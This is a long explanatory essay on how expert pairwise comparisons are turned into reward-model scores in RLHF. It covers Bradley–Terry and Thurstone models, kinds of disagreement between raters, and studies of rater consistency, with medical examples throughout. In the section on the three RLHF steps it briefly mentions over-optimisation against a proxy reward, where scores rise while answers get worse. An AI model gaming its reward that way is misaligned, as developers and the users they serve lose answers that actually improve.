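# Pairwise Preferences as Measurements of Expert Judgement: Reliability and the Assumption of a Single Quality

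## From an expert's choice to a reward model

A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect many of these judgements and train their models on them, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contract workers and ordinary users can supply the comparisons for everyday prompts. For specialist subjects such as medicine, developers also turn to experts, because a layperson may not be able to tell a safe medical answer from one that only sounds right.

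The doctor's choice usually influences the language model through a second model, called the reward model. Developers train the reward model on many such choices so that it can assign a number to any answer, then use these numbers to train the language model. They treat the number as a measure of how good the answer is. Whether this is justified depends on how consistently experts choose, and on whether experts who choose differently are making random errors about one shared quality or applying different standards.

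### One prompt, two answers

Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's question. They then collect comparisons and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

In an invented example, a user writes that her father is 78, started a new blood-pressure tablet last week and now gets dizzy when he stands up. She asks whether he should stop taking it. The language model, which can already answer questions at this stage, generates two replies. Answer 1 is short. It says that he should not stop on his own, that he should sit down when dizzy, and that someone should ring the prescriber today. Answer 2 is longer. It explains why blood pressure can fall on standing, describes how to get up slowly and take readings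 at home, and suggests an appointment this week.

A doctor reads both answers and picks answer 1. The software stores the prompt, answer 1 with the label "preferred" ("chosen" in many datasets) and answer 2 with the label "rejected". Some interfaces also let the doctor record how much better the preferred answer was, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this to the choice alone before training. The stored data usually omits her reasons too. *ProMedical* (2026), a proposal for training medical models on finer criteria, criticizes comparisons because a two-way label records neither the size of the preference nor the trade-off between safety and helpfulness behind it. The label is also relative. Lambert points out that both answers may be wrong, in which case the preferred one is only less wrong than the other.

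To build the reward model, the developer usually starts from the language model itself and adds a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, the score. Training adjusts the model so that, for every pair in the dataset, the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. The usual rule for this is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an expert prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The standard version has no input for who made the choice. After training on enough pairs, the reward model can score answers to prompts that no doctor has seen.

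In the last step, the language model generates several answers to each new prompt, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The doctor's choices now affect training only through the scores, which Lambert warns are at best a proxy for what people want. Training too hard against a proxy produces over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Developers therefore constrain the language model to stay close to its starting version.

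Some medical systems skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists MedFound among the models aligned with expert preferences this way. DPO uses the same kind of preferred and rejected pairs that a reward model does, so the question about the data remains.

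### In what sense this is a measurement

The reward model's score is an estimate of an answer's unobserved quality, inferred from the experts' choices in the dataset, much as an examiner infers a pupil's ability in mathematics from right and wrong answers. In the Bradley–Terry model, every answer has a hidden strength, and the observed choices are a noisy reflection of it.

This inference rests on premises that RLHF pipelines seldom make explicit. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists three: the person has a preference between the answers, the task captures that preference, and combining the responses of people who disagree recovers the true signal. According to the paper, these hold to varying degrees, which seems right. A family doctor who sees dizzy elderly patients every week probably does have a settled view about answers 1 and 2. If she is shown two answers that differ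 only in paragraph order, she will still pick one because the interface requires it, and the dataset will record that choice in the same form as the first.

Reliability and validity both matter here, and people often confuse them. A measurement is reliable to the extent that it would come out the same with other experts or on another occasion. It is valid to the extent that it captures what it is meant to capture, such as whether following the answer would be safe for the patient.

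High reliability does not guarantee validity. *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein's summary of the 2021 book they wrote with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, describes five shooters whose shots all land in a tight cluster below and to the left of the bullseye. Similarly, suppose five doctors trained under a dosing guideline that newer trials have overturned. They compare two answers, one that follows the old guideline and one that follows the new. All five prefer the old dose, and would do so again next month, even though it is wrong.

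Kahneman gives the arithmetic behind this in Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. Overall error, taken as the average of the squared errors, splits into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of the errors around that average. Suppose the five doctors had rated the outdated answer 8, 8, 8, 7 and 9 on a ten-point scale, when a 3 would have been right. The errors are 5, 5, 5, 4 and 6. Their average is 5, so bias² is 25, noise² is 0.4 and the mean squared error is 25.4. Averaging the five ratings removes the 0.4 but leaves the 25, which recruiting fifty more doctors from the same school would not reduce.

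Kahneman points out that an organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answer, by giving the same case to several people and looking at the spread of their judgements. Measuring bias does require knowing it, which for medical answers means having patient outcomes, or at least strong trial evidence, and a comparison dataset contains neither. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is high in noise and low in bias, compared with preferences that a language model generates. It is hard to assume low bias when the preferences come from a handful of doctors who had the same training.

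### Three ways two doctors can differ

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise further by its source. Their example is two criminal judges, but the scheme fits doctors equally well. In the table below, two imaginary doctors rate answers to the question about the dizzy father on a ten-point scale, and one of them rates the same answers again a month later. Answer 3 is new, a generic reply that dizziness has many causes and that the father should consult a professional.

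| | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor B, a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 (short, ring the prescriber today) | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Answer 2 (long, explains and advises) | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Answer 3 (generic) | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 7 | 4 | 4 |

Doctor B is stricter than Doctor A, and her average is three points lower. This is a level difference, meaning that one expert is harsher or more lenient than another on all answers alike.

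The two doctors still differ after each one's average is subtracted. Doctor A scores answer 1 two points above his own average and answer 2 exactly at it, while Doctor B does the reverse. Perhaps Doctor A cares most about getting the father to a prescriber quickly, and Doctor B cares most about whether the family will understand what is going on. This is a pattern difference, in which experts order the same answers differently because they weigh things differently. Sibony and Sunstein write that in many cases this is the largest of the three sources.

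Finally, when Doctor B scores the same answers again a month later, she gives answer 2 one point less and answer 3 one point more. This is occasion noise, which occurs when the same expert judges the same case differently at another time. *How noisy is your company*, in Strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

The third column of ratings helps explain why the doctors disagreed. Doctor B preferred answer 2 to answer 1 on both occasions, which is some evidence that she weighs things differently from Doctor A. If her order had flipped the second time, the original disagreement might have been just an off day. A study that asks each expert only once cannot separate a pattern difference from occasion noise on any single case.

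The book's terms for the first two sources are level noise and pattern noise. "Difference" is the more careful word here, because Kahneman defines noise as unwanted variability. He says in the same interview that some diversity is valuable, for example in a team whose members have different expertise. Calling the gap between Doctor A and Doctor B noise would assume that we should want Doctor B to judge like Doctor A, which is an open question.

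### One quality, few experts

When we convert the ratings into comparisons, both doctors prefer answers 1 and 2 to answer 3, and they disagree only about whether answer 1 is better than answer 2. The three-point gap in strictness disappears because a comparison records only which answer a doctor prefers, not how high a score the doctor gives it. This is an advantage of comparisons, but they do not remove pattern differences or occasion noise.

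A standard reward model interprets the split under the single-quality assumption, which says that one number per answer, the same for all experts, explains their choices up to random error. Occasion noise fits this assumption, since it is roughly what "random error" means. A stable pattern difference violates it, because no pair of numbers can put answer 1 above answer 2 for Doctor A and below it for Doctor B. However, a single split vote looks the same in the data whether the doctors hold opposite standards or find the two answers about equally good and choose almost at random. Distinguishing these explanations requires many cases or repeat judgements from the same experts.

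The assumption is common far beyond medicine. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) describe it as the shared premise of methods that learn from human feedback. The premise is that suitably aggregated judgements give a valid signal, and that disagreement is noise that more data will reduce. This can be a tolerable approximation with a large and varied crowd, at least for individual quirks, because no one person supplies much of the data.

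Experts are a harder case, partly because there are so few of them. Jafari and colleagues worked with three psychiatrists. If three people each label a third of a dataset, each person's own standard determines a third of the labels. Adding more experts is expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000, and that figure is not specific to doctors. A developer who doubts a crowdworker's label can ask an expert, but when two psychiatrists disagree there is no obvious person to ask next, so the developer may be tempted to average their labels without looking into the disagreement.

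A small set of expert labels may have a large effect on a model. Jafari and colleagues cite work in which around 1,000 carefully selected examples were enough to fine-tune a model for a specialist task, and argue that disagreement among the experts behind such a set has outsized consequences. The inference is plausible, but the evidence is less direct than it sounds. Lambert discusses a similar claim about small datasets, but those contain example answers for a language model to imitate, whereas a reward model needs comparisons. He accepts that a few thousand such examples can change a model substantially, but adds that the gains show up on a narrow set of tests and do not always extend to harder abilities. His discussion does not establish how few comparisons it takes for one doctor's standard to noticeably affect a reward model.

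Doctors share textbooks, guidelines and examinations, so it is reasonable to expect them to agree with each other more than members of the public do. That expectation needs to be tested, however, and the three psychiatrists agreed poorly even after a joint training session on the rating scales.

### Comparisons, ratings and rubric grades

The psychiatrists' judgements were ratings, though, and much expert feedback does not compare two answers with each other, as a pairwise comparison does. In a rating, the expert scores one answer on a scale, say 4 out of 5 for safety. In a rubric grade, the expert checks one answer against a list of written criteria, such as "advises against stopping the tablet without medical advice", and marks each as met or not met.

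Agreement measured with ratings, rubric grades or pairwise choices does not automatically carry over to the other two. Ratings also reflect how strict each expert is, a weakness that *ProMedical* also notes, so poor agreement on ratings can overstate how often the same experts would choose differently. Doctors A and B never gave an answer the same rating, yet they agreed on two of three comparisons. Rubric grades can instead understate disagreement. Two doctors may give answers 1 and 2 identical grades because both answers meet every criterion, but disagree about which is better.

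Developers also convert ratings into comparisons. Lambert describes a common recipe that treats the highest-rated of several answers as the preferred one and pairs it with a randomly chosen lower-rated answer. The result looks like a comparison, although nobody compared the two answers. In the training methods Lambert surveys, a language model typically writes the rubric criteria, so grades based on them are not evidence about doctors' judgement.

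Preference data built from physicians' answers may not record physicians' preferences. *PrivMedChat* (2026), a system for training medical chatbots while protecting patients' privacy, builds roughly 10,000 to 50,000 preference pairs without manual annotation. The preferred answer is a physician's original reply to a patient. The rejected one comes from a general-purpose language model instructed to behave as a non-expert and avoid detailed diagnosis. The label in each pair records who wrote the answer, and no doctor had to choose between the two.

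## How a comparison is elicited, and what it leaves out

Asking doctors to score each answer out of ten is quicker than showing them pairs and gives more detail. The case for comparisons goes back to psychology, where Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) showed how to place things on a scale using only choices between them.

### Thurstone's law

Suppose a doctor judges the same two answers on many occasions. In Thurstone's account, her impression of each answer varies around a typical value, and each time she picks whichever answer seems better at that moment. If the typical values are far apart she will almost always pick the same answer, and if they are close she will often switch. We can therefore work out the distance between the answers from how often she picks each one:

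S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two answers on the scale. σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of her impressions of each answer, and r is the correlation between those impressions. x₁₂ is the proportion of times she picks answer 1, converted into standard deviations on a normal curve. If she picks answer 1 half the time, x₁₂ is 0 and the two answers are at the same point on the scale. If she picks it 84% of the time, x₁₂ is about 1, and at 98% it is about 2.

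The law depends on people being somewhat inconsistent. If the doctor picks answer 1 every time, x₁₂ has no finite value, and we learn that answer 1 is better but not by how much. Developers also usually have only one judgement of a pair from each of a few doctors, or a single judgement in total, and they pool the choices across doctors and pairs. They are then using disagreement between doctors in place of one doctor's inconsistency, which makes sense only if the doctors share a scale.

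### What cancels and what stays

Researchers on school examinations took up Thurstone's method partly because examiners differ in strictness. When judges mark work one piece at a time, each judge's leniency or severity affects the marks, as Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) note in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*. In *Finding a proper role for human judgement in the examination system*, Pollitt and Elliott (2003) describe an alternative in which examiners compare each script directly with another instead of with an internal standard. According to *Comparative judgement in education research*, this relies on the assumption that people are consistent in relative judgements but not in absolute ones. For example, most people can tell which of two parcels is heavier but find it hard to guess the weight of one.

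A little algebra shows why strictness stops mattering. Suppose an expert's rating of an answer is made up of four parts:

rating = shared quality + level + pattern + error

The level is a personal constant that the expert adds to every answer. When the same expert compares two answers, the constant appears on both sides and drops out:

difference in ratings = difference in shared quality + difference in pattern + difference in error

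The pattern part depends on the answer as well as the expert, so it remains in a comparison. The table splits the earlier ratings from Doctors A and B into shared quality, level and pattern. Shared quality is the average of the two doctors' ratings for that answer, and level is the difference between a doctor's average and the joint average of 5.5. Because each doctor rated each answer only once, the pattern column also contains any error.

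| | Rating | Shared quality | Level | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A, answer 1 | 9 | 6.5 | +1.5 | +1 |
| Doctor A, answer 2 | 7 | 6.5 | +1.5 | −1 |
| Doctor B, answer 1 | 4 | 6.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Doctor B, answer 2 | 6 | 6.5 | −1.5 | +1 |

Doctor A puts answer 1 two points ahead of the other answer, and Doctor B puts it two points behind. These differences show how each doctor rates the answers relative to each other, but no longer show how high or low each doctor's scores were overall.

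The cancellation works only if one person judges both answers. Doctor A gave answer 3, the generic one, a 5, and Doctor B gave answer 1 a 4. A developer who pairs those two ratings would record answer 3 as better, although both doctors prefer answer 1.

### Experiments that used both formats

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting rate and compare 150 paintings. Three categories of 50 paintings were each assigned a different group of five specialists. The specialists first rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs per category on the same aspects, picking one painting or declaring a tie.

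The researchers turned each specialist's judgements into a ranking and correlated it with the group's consensus ranking, using Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order. The specialists' correlations ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 with comparisons and from 0.714 to 0.870 with ratings. The specialists also used the rating scale very differently. One specialist's scores averaged 2.30 and another's averaged 3.65, and the share of scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81% across specialists.

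Some of the advantage of comparing may come from the extra work. Each specialist rated a painting once per aspect but saw it in about 24 comparisons. Comparing took roughly 108 hours in total and rating took 7. The specialists also always rated first, so they already knew the paintings when they compared them. For a closer check, Zhao and colleagues converted each specialist's ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs. All five specialists agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared directly and on 28.7% when the choices came from ratings. These two figures still aren't fully comparable, because a five-point scale forces many of the 50 paintings to share a score.

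Zhao and colleagues found that one specialist's comparison ranking correlated 0.860 with the full panel's, while the averaged ratings of three specialists correlated 0.910 with the full panel's ratings. Based on average times, the three raters would have needed about an hour and a half in total, and the single comparer about seven hours. The raters' correlation is inflated because their own ratings are included in those of the five-person panel. Still, a developer with a fixed budget could sometimes do better by hiring more experts to give quick ratings.

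Doctors have also tried both formats, though on images. In *How subjective CT image quality assessment becomes surprisingly reliable* (2024), Hoeijmakers, Martens and colleagues had five radiologists and one trainee judge the quality of two sets of 50 abdominal CT scans. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance in the judgements that comes from real differences between the scans. Comparisons raised the ICC of the group's averaged judgements from 0.665 to 0.785 in the set with large quality differences, and from 0.276 to 0.562 in the set with small differences. The confidence intervals overlap in both sets.

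Part of that gain follows from the arithmetic. The version of the ICC that Hoeijmakers and colleagues used counts it as disagreement when one observer scores everything lower than another. Their comparison method produced a ranking from each observer, and everyone's ranks have the same average, so it removed these differences whether or not the radiologists became any better at telling the scans apart.

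A ranking is still only relative, so Zhao and colleagues picked a few paintings whose ratings agreed closely and used them to place the rankings on the 1–5 scale.

### Ties, strength, order and discussion

With a tie option, the doctor doesn't have to pick an answer when she sees no difference, but her judgements then also depend on how small a difference has to be before she calls it a tie. In the painting experiment, one specialist never used the tie button and another used it for 25.7% of judgements. Unlike a doctor's strictness, this threshold doesn't cancel out when she compares two answers.

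How a study handles ties can also change the agreement it reports. In *Explaining Human Preferences via Metrics for Structured 3D Reconstruction*, Langerman, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 11 professional 3D modellers and seven other people compare computer-made wireframes of buildings. Each pair of annotators scored one point for making the same choice, half a point if only one of them said "equal", and none for opposite choices. Average agreement was about 80% with ties included and 90% without them.

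When Langerman and colleagues included ties, the annotators fell into two clusters. One seemed to care more about accurate corners and the other about accurate edges. The second cluster was also more willing to call two poor wireframes equal. The clusters disappeared when the researchers counted only decisive choices, so they may have mostly reflected how people used the "equal" button. But leaving out ties also leaves out close cases, where a difference in priorities would be most likely to show.

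Preference datasets often leave out ties. In *EditScore* (2025), Luo, Wang and colleagues had experts sort five edited images into tiers, then formed pairs only from images in different tiers. A reward model trained on such pairs gets no direct evidence that experts found two outputs equally good.

On some forms, raters also mark how much better the chosen answer is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied whether people like chatbot replies that draw on remembered personal details, used five options running from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Such options recover some information that a bare choice omits. They also reintroduce differences in how raters use a scale, because one doctor's "slightly" may be another's "much". Hoeijmakers and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on photo and video quality in which asking for the size of the difference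 did not improve the results.

The position of the options can also affect which one people choose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. Among the painting specialists, the share of judgements favouring the painting labelled A ranged from 52.8% to 70.0%. Some specialists may have favoured one side, or the better painting may have been labelled A more often.

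A developer can protect against a preference for one side by randomising where each answer appears. The preference then no longer helps any particular answer on average, but it still adds noise to individual labels. Showing some pairs twice with the sides swapped measures the effect directly.

Finally, experts can discuss a comparison before they label it. Luo and colleagues tested this with specialists in generative AI. Four worked alone, and eight worked in teams of two that had to settle on a joint ranking. For how well an edit preserved the rest of the image, the rate of full agreement was 82.88% among the individuals and 95.00% among the teams. For overall quality, it was 79.06% among the individuals and 90.32% among the teams.

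Luo and colleagues credit the discussions with catching small visual flaws that one person would miss. That is plausible for a distorted background, and a second doctor might likewise spot a wrong dose. But two pairs would tend to agree more than two individuals even if nobody spotted anything new, because each pair has already merged two opinions. A joint label also doesn't record how the pair reached it. If a senior doctor talks a junior colleague out of a reasonable objection, the dataset contains one confident choice and no sign of disagreement.

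Once the two doctors have talked, a developer also can't count their opinions as two independent votes. In the final dataset, Luo and colleagues had only one pair of experts label each sample, so there is no way to tell which samples other experts would have contested. It would be safer to collect each expert's private choice before they talk and store it with the group's decision.

### Asking the same person again

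If a doctor holds a real preference between two answers, she should usually make the same choice later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested this kind of consistency with ten of its participants, ordinary chatbot users recruited online. Three days after the first session, they saw the same pairs again without being shown their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%).

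| First choice | Same side after three days | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Someone guessing between two answers would make the same choice twice about 50% of the time. A rate of 68% would result if, for example, every participant had a usual favourite in each pair and picked it 80% of the time, because she would repeat her choice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Two people with the same favourites would also agree only 68% of the time.

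It makes sense that strong preferences would last better, and the researchers used only the "much better" pairs when they tested their model. But there were only 75 comparisons, and even if they are treated as independent, a gap this large between "slightly" and "much" would turn up by chance about one time in six. Discarding the weaker choices also makes the people who produced the dataset look more settled in their preferences than they were.

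Experts have done better on repeats, under easier conditions. Individual painting specialists gave the same answer on 78.3% to 93.3% of repeated pairs. Langerman and colleagues found an average of 89.4% across their professional modellers and other annotators. In the painting experiment, though, a repeat could come after only ten other pairs, so a specialist might have remembered her earlier answer. These figures are weak evidence of whether she would choose the same way next month.

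The radiologists judged a second set of scans after at least two weeks. Both sets contained the same 25 originals, and Hoeijmakers and colleagues checked how stable each observer's ranking of them was. With comparisons, the ICC ranged from 0.078 to 0.826 across observers. Four of the six were more stable than they had been with ratings, one was about the same and one was less stable. However, the radiologists did not see the same pairs again, and the other 25 scans in each set were different, so a scan's rank could change even if the radiologist's opinion of it did not.

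It is hard to find a study that asks doctors to compare the same two AI answers again after days or weeks. Without one, we can't say how much of the disagreement between doctors on this task is occasion noise.

### Labels with no settled preference behind them

An unstable choice could mean that a person has a weak preference, or that she has none and the form required an answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check which it is before deciding how to combine people's labels. They borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research for an answer with no opinion behind it, and distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out. They accept that someone who picks answer A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning from, but say that a non-attitude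 contains nothing to learn.

Ghafouri and colleagues studied ratings rather than comparisons, using PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. One person in it rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They chose these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the figures can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are. Comparisons may also be steadier than ratings. If a person is simply more generous on some days, that generosity applies to both answers in a pair and doesn't affect which one they choose.

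Wu had fifty online participants pick the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice on a separate page. On 200 trials in total, that page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report the switch 91% of the time. One participant had chosen a response linking the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page showed the other response, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

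This is good evidence against relying on explanations that people write afterwards. It is weaker evidence that the original choices were arbitrary, since people may make a sensible choice about an unfamiliar text and soon forget its wording. Wu notes that participants in an earlier experiment on their moral views missed a smaller share of the switches, 67%. A doctor who has just rejected an answer telling a patient to stop taking a tablet might well notice if it were presented as the one she chose, but nobody seems to have tested this with doctors.

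The rater's condition may also affect the label. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that strain, long stretches on the task and earlier exposure to distressing material could shift what people prefer. They expect strained raters to favour replies that offer immediate emotional validation. If 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose such a reply, the overall preference for it rises by 0.20 × 15 = 3 percentage points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the shift, because it is always in the same direction.

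Those numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence from preference raters, and they rely mostly on reports of strain among content moderators. The idea is reasonable, and would apply equally to a doctor comparing answers after a long clinic, but it is still a hypothesis. Testing it would require knowing who made each choice, when they made it, and what they had been looking at beforehand. The preference data available to outside researchers usually lacks that record of what raters had seen before.

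## How the Bradley–Terry model turns choices into scores

However a developer collects the choices, the next step is to convert them into scores. The usual formula for this is almost a century old. The mathematician Zermelo worked it out in 1928 to rank chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. For two answers A and B with scores r(A) and r(B), it is:

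P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The expression on the right is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability that A is chosen is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's score is one point higher and 88% if it is two points higher.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. A 70% chance means odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.33. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds that A beats B is r(A) − r(B).

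### A noisy impression of one shared quality

We can derive the formula from a short story about how a doctor chooses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions it needs when the things compared are a language model's answers. Each answer has one true quality, r. A doctor's impression of the answer is that quality plus an error:

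impression of A = r(A) + error(A)

As in Thurstone's account, she picks whichever answer seems better, so she picks A whenever

error(B) − error(A) < r(A) − r(B)

How often this happens depends on how the errors vary. Suppose each error is an independent draw from the same Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians often use for extremes such as a river's highest level in a year. The difference between two errors then follows a logistic distribution, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the exact chance that this difference falls below r(A) − r(B).

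If the errors instead follow a normal curve, and all impressions vary equally and independently, we get a simple case of Thurstone's model. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar results in practice. Sun and colleagues say Bradley–Terry is preferred because it fits data better and is mathematically more convenient.

This derivation assumes that each doctor has fixed biases and would always make the same choice for a given pair, so the randomness comes from which doctor receives the pair. Sun and colleagues point out that the same formula follows if the randomness arises in the comparison itself. A 70% preference for A could therefore mean that seven doctors in ten would always choose A, or that every doctor would choose it seven times in ten. The error term includes both pattern differences and occasion noise.

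The assumption that errors are independent is demanding. A doctor who values full explanations will tend to overrate long answers and underrate short ones, relative to the shared quality. Her errors are then not independent, because her error on one long answer helps predict her error on the next.

### Fitting the scores

Training starts from the recorded choices and looks for scores that make them probable. For each comparison, the developer computes a loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

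loss = −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

Here P comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, and the logarithm is the natural one. The table gives the loss for several score gaps.

| Score gap | Predicted chance that the higher-scoring answer wins | Loss if the expert picks it | Loss if the expert picks the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
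| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

A confident wrong prediction gives a much larger loss than a less confident one. If experts choose A over B 70% of the time, a very large gap between the two scores would therefore give a large loss on the other 30% of choices. The average loss for that pair is lowest at a gap of 0.85, where the predicted chance of choosing A is also 70%.

In the classical version of the model, each item has its own score. The best-fitting scores make each item's expected number of wins against the opponents it faced equal to its actual number of wins. This works well when each item takes part in many comparisons. Sun and colleagues give the example of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare chatbots. It had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average.

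Reward-model datasets, by contrast, typically contain two answers to each prompt and one comparison between them, so N answers come with only N/2 comparisons. According to Sun and colleagues, the number of comparisons needed to estimate N separate scores grows at least as fast as N log N. A more basic problem is that the classical method gives an infinite score to any answer that wins its only comparison, because raising that answer's score always improves the fit.

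A neural reward model avoids this by computing scores from the text instead of storing one for each answer. Sports analysts similarly estimate a new team's strength from its players or budget. If answers that tell patients to contact the prescriber tend to win across thousands of prompts, training will raise the scores of other answers that do the same.

This sharing between prompts makes one comparison per answer usable. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a neural network's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. One condition is that there is a true reward function smooth enough to learn, so the proof addresses the shortage of comparisons but assumes a single shared quality.

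The network must also learn which features of the text explain a choice. In the example of the dizzy father, a doctor preferred the answer that was both shorter and more urgent. That label fits a preference for brevity as well as it fits a preference for urgency, and only other comparisons can separate the two. A network this flexible can also memorise its training data. Lambert says that, to avoid this, developers most commonly train a reward model for only one pass over the data.

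### From two comparisons to a third

Suppose doctors prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, and answer B to answer C 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then leaves no freedom about A and C:

- A over B: odds of 7/3, so a score gap of log(7/3) = 0.847
- B over C: odds of 7/3, so a score gap of 0.847
- A over C: a score gap of 1.695, so odds of 49/9 and a probability of 49/58, or about 84.5%

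Thurstone's normal version gives 85.3%. In either case, the prediction follows even if nobody has ever compared A with C.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes transitivity, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. People sometimes violate this by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that no three scores can reproduce. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, say that cycles occur when different attributes dominate different comparisons. A doctor might prefer A to B because A is safer, B to C because B is clearer, and C to A because C is much shorter and the two seem to differ only slightly in safety.

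However, the model requires the log-odds to add up exactly, not just a consistent order. If doctors preferred A to C 75% of the time, A would still be best and C still worst, but no set of scores would give 70%, 70% and 75%. Hamilton and colleagues trace this requirement to the statistician Good, who proposed it in 1955 as perhaps the simplest way to keep comparisons consistent with one another.

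In some cases the log-odds would not add up. Suppose A and B are both good answers that take different approaches, and doctors split evenly between them. C is a copy of B with an obvious spelling mistake, so 95% of doctors prefer B to C. A and B then have equal scores, so the model implies that 95% of doctors will prefer A to C. But about half of the doctors prefer B's approach, and few of them would switch to A because of a spelling mistake, so the real figure is probably only a little above 50%.

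The model goes wrong here because B and C are nearly the same text. Whatever leads a doctor to overrate B will also lead her to overrate C, so her two errors are not independent. Thurstone's full law includes a term for correlated impressions that the Bradley–Terry model lacks.

The calculation also doesn't depend on who made each choice. If family doctors had compared A with B and cardiologists had compared B with C, the model would still combine the two results to get 84.5%. But neither group would have compared A with C, and the two groups might disagree about that pair.

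### What the scores mean

Since the formula uses only r(A) − r(B), adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions. We therefore can't tell from a score of 3 or −3 alone whether an answer is good or bad. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), which proposes a reward model based on explicit quality ratings, points out that such relative scores give no trustworthy cut-off for accepting an answer.

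Scores for different prompts are also hard to compare. When every comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, a developer could add a different constant to each prompt's scores without changing any prediction. The doctors' choices therefore don't determine the overall level of the scores that the network produces for each prompt.

The unit of the scores depends on how noisy the choices are. Suppose the true qualities of two answers differ by 2 on some scale. If the errors in experts' judgements have a spread of 1 on that scale (the scale parameter of the logistic distribution), experts will choose the better answer 88% of the time, and the fitted gap will be 2. If the spread is 4, they will choose it only 62% of the time, and the fitted gap will be 0.5, even though the answers are the same. Sun and colleagues describe the spread as a constant that one can absorb into the scores.

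A reward model therefore treats disagreement between experts as a small difference in quality. If doctors split 60 to 40 over whether the dizzy father should stop his tablet before he reaches the prescriber, the fitted gap between the two answers is about 0.4, although both sides may think the difference is critical. If 95% of doctors prefer an answer to an otherwise identical one with a spelling mistake, the gap is about 2.9, seven times the gap for the decision about the tablet.

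This matters more because the noise probably varies by subject. If it were the same everywhere, all gaps between scores would shrink or grow together. Doctors are likely to agree more about the dose of a drug with a settled guideline than about how firmly to challenge a patient's beliefs in a mental health conversation. If one reward model covers both subjects, equal differences in quality will produce smaller gaps between scores in mental health.

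### How much better, or only which is better

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object to reading the gaps between scores as amounts of quality. In their example, people would choose an answer without an obvious spelling error over one with it almost every time, and would do the same for an answer without dangerous medical advice. The Bradley–Terry model would therefore treat the two improvements as equally large. The frequency of a choice shows how reliably people notice a difference, not how much the difference matters.

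The problem becomes serious when a developer chooses between models. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one model corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, and the correction is worth 100 units to the person judging. Another model has slightly better wording on two other prompts, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is far more valuable.

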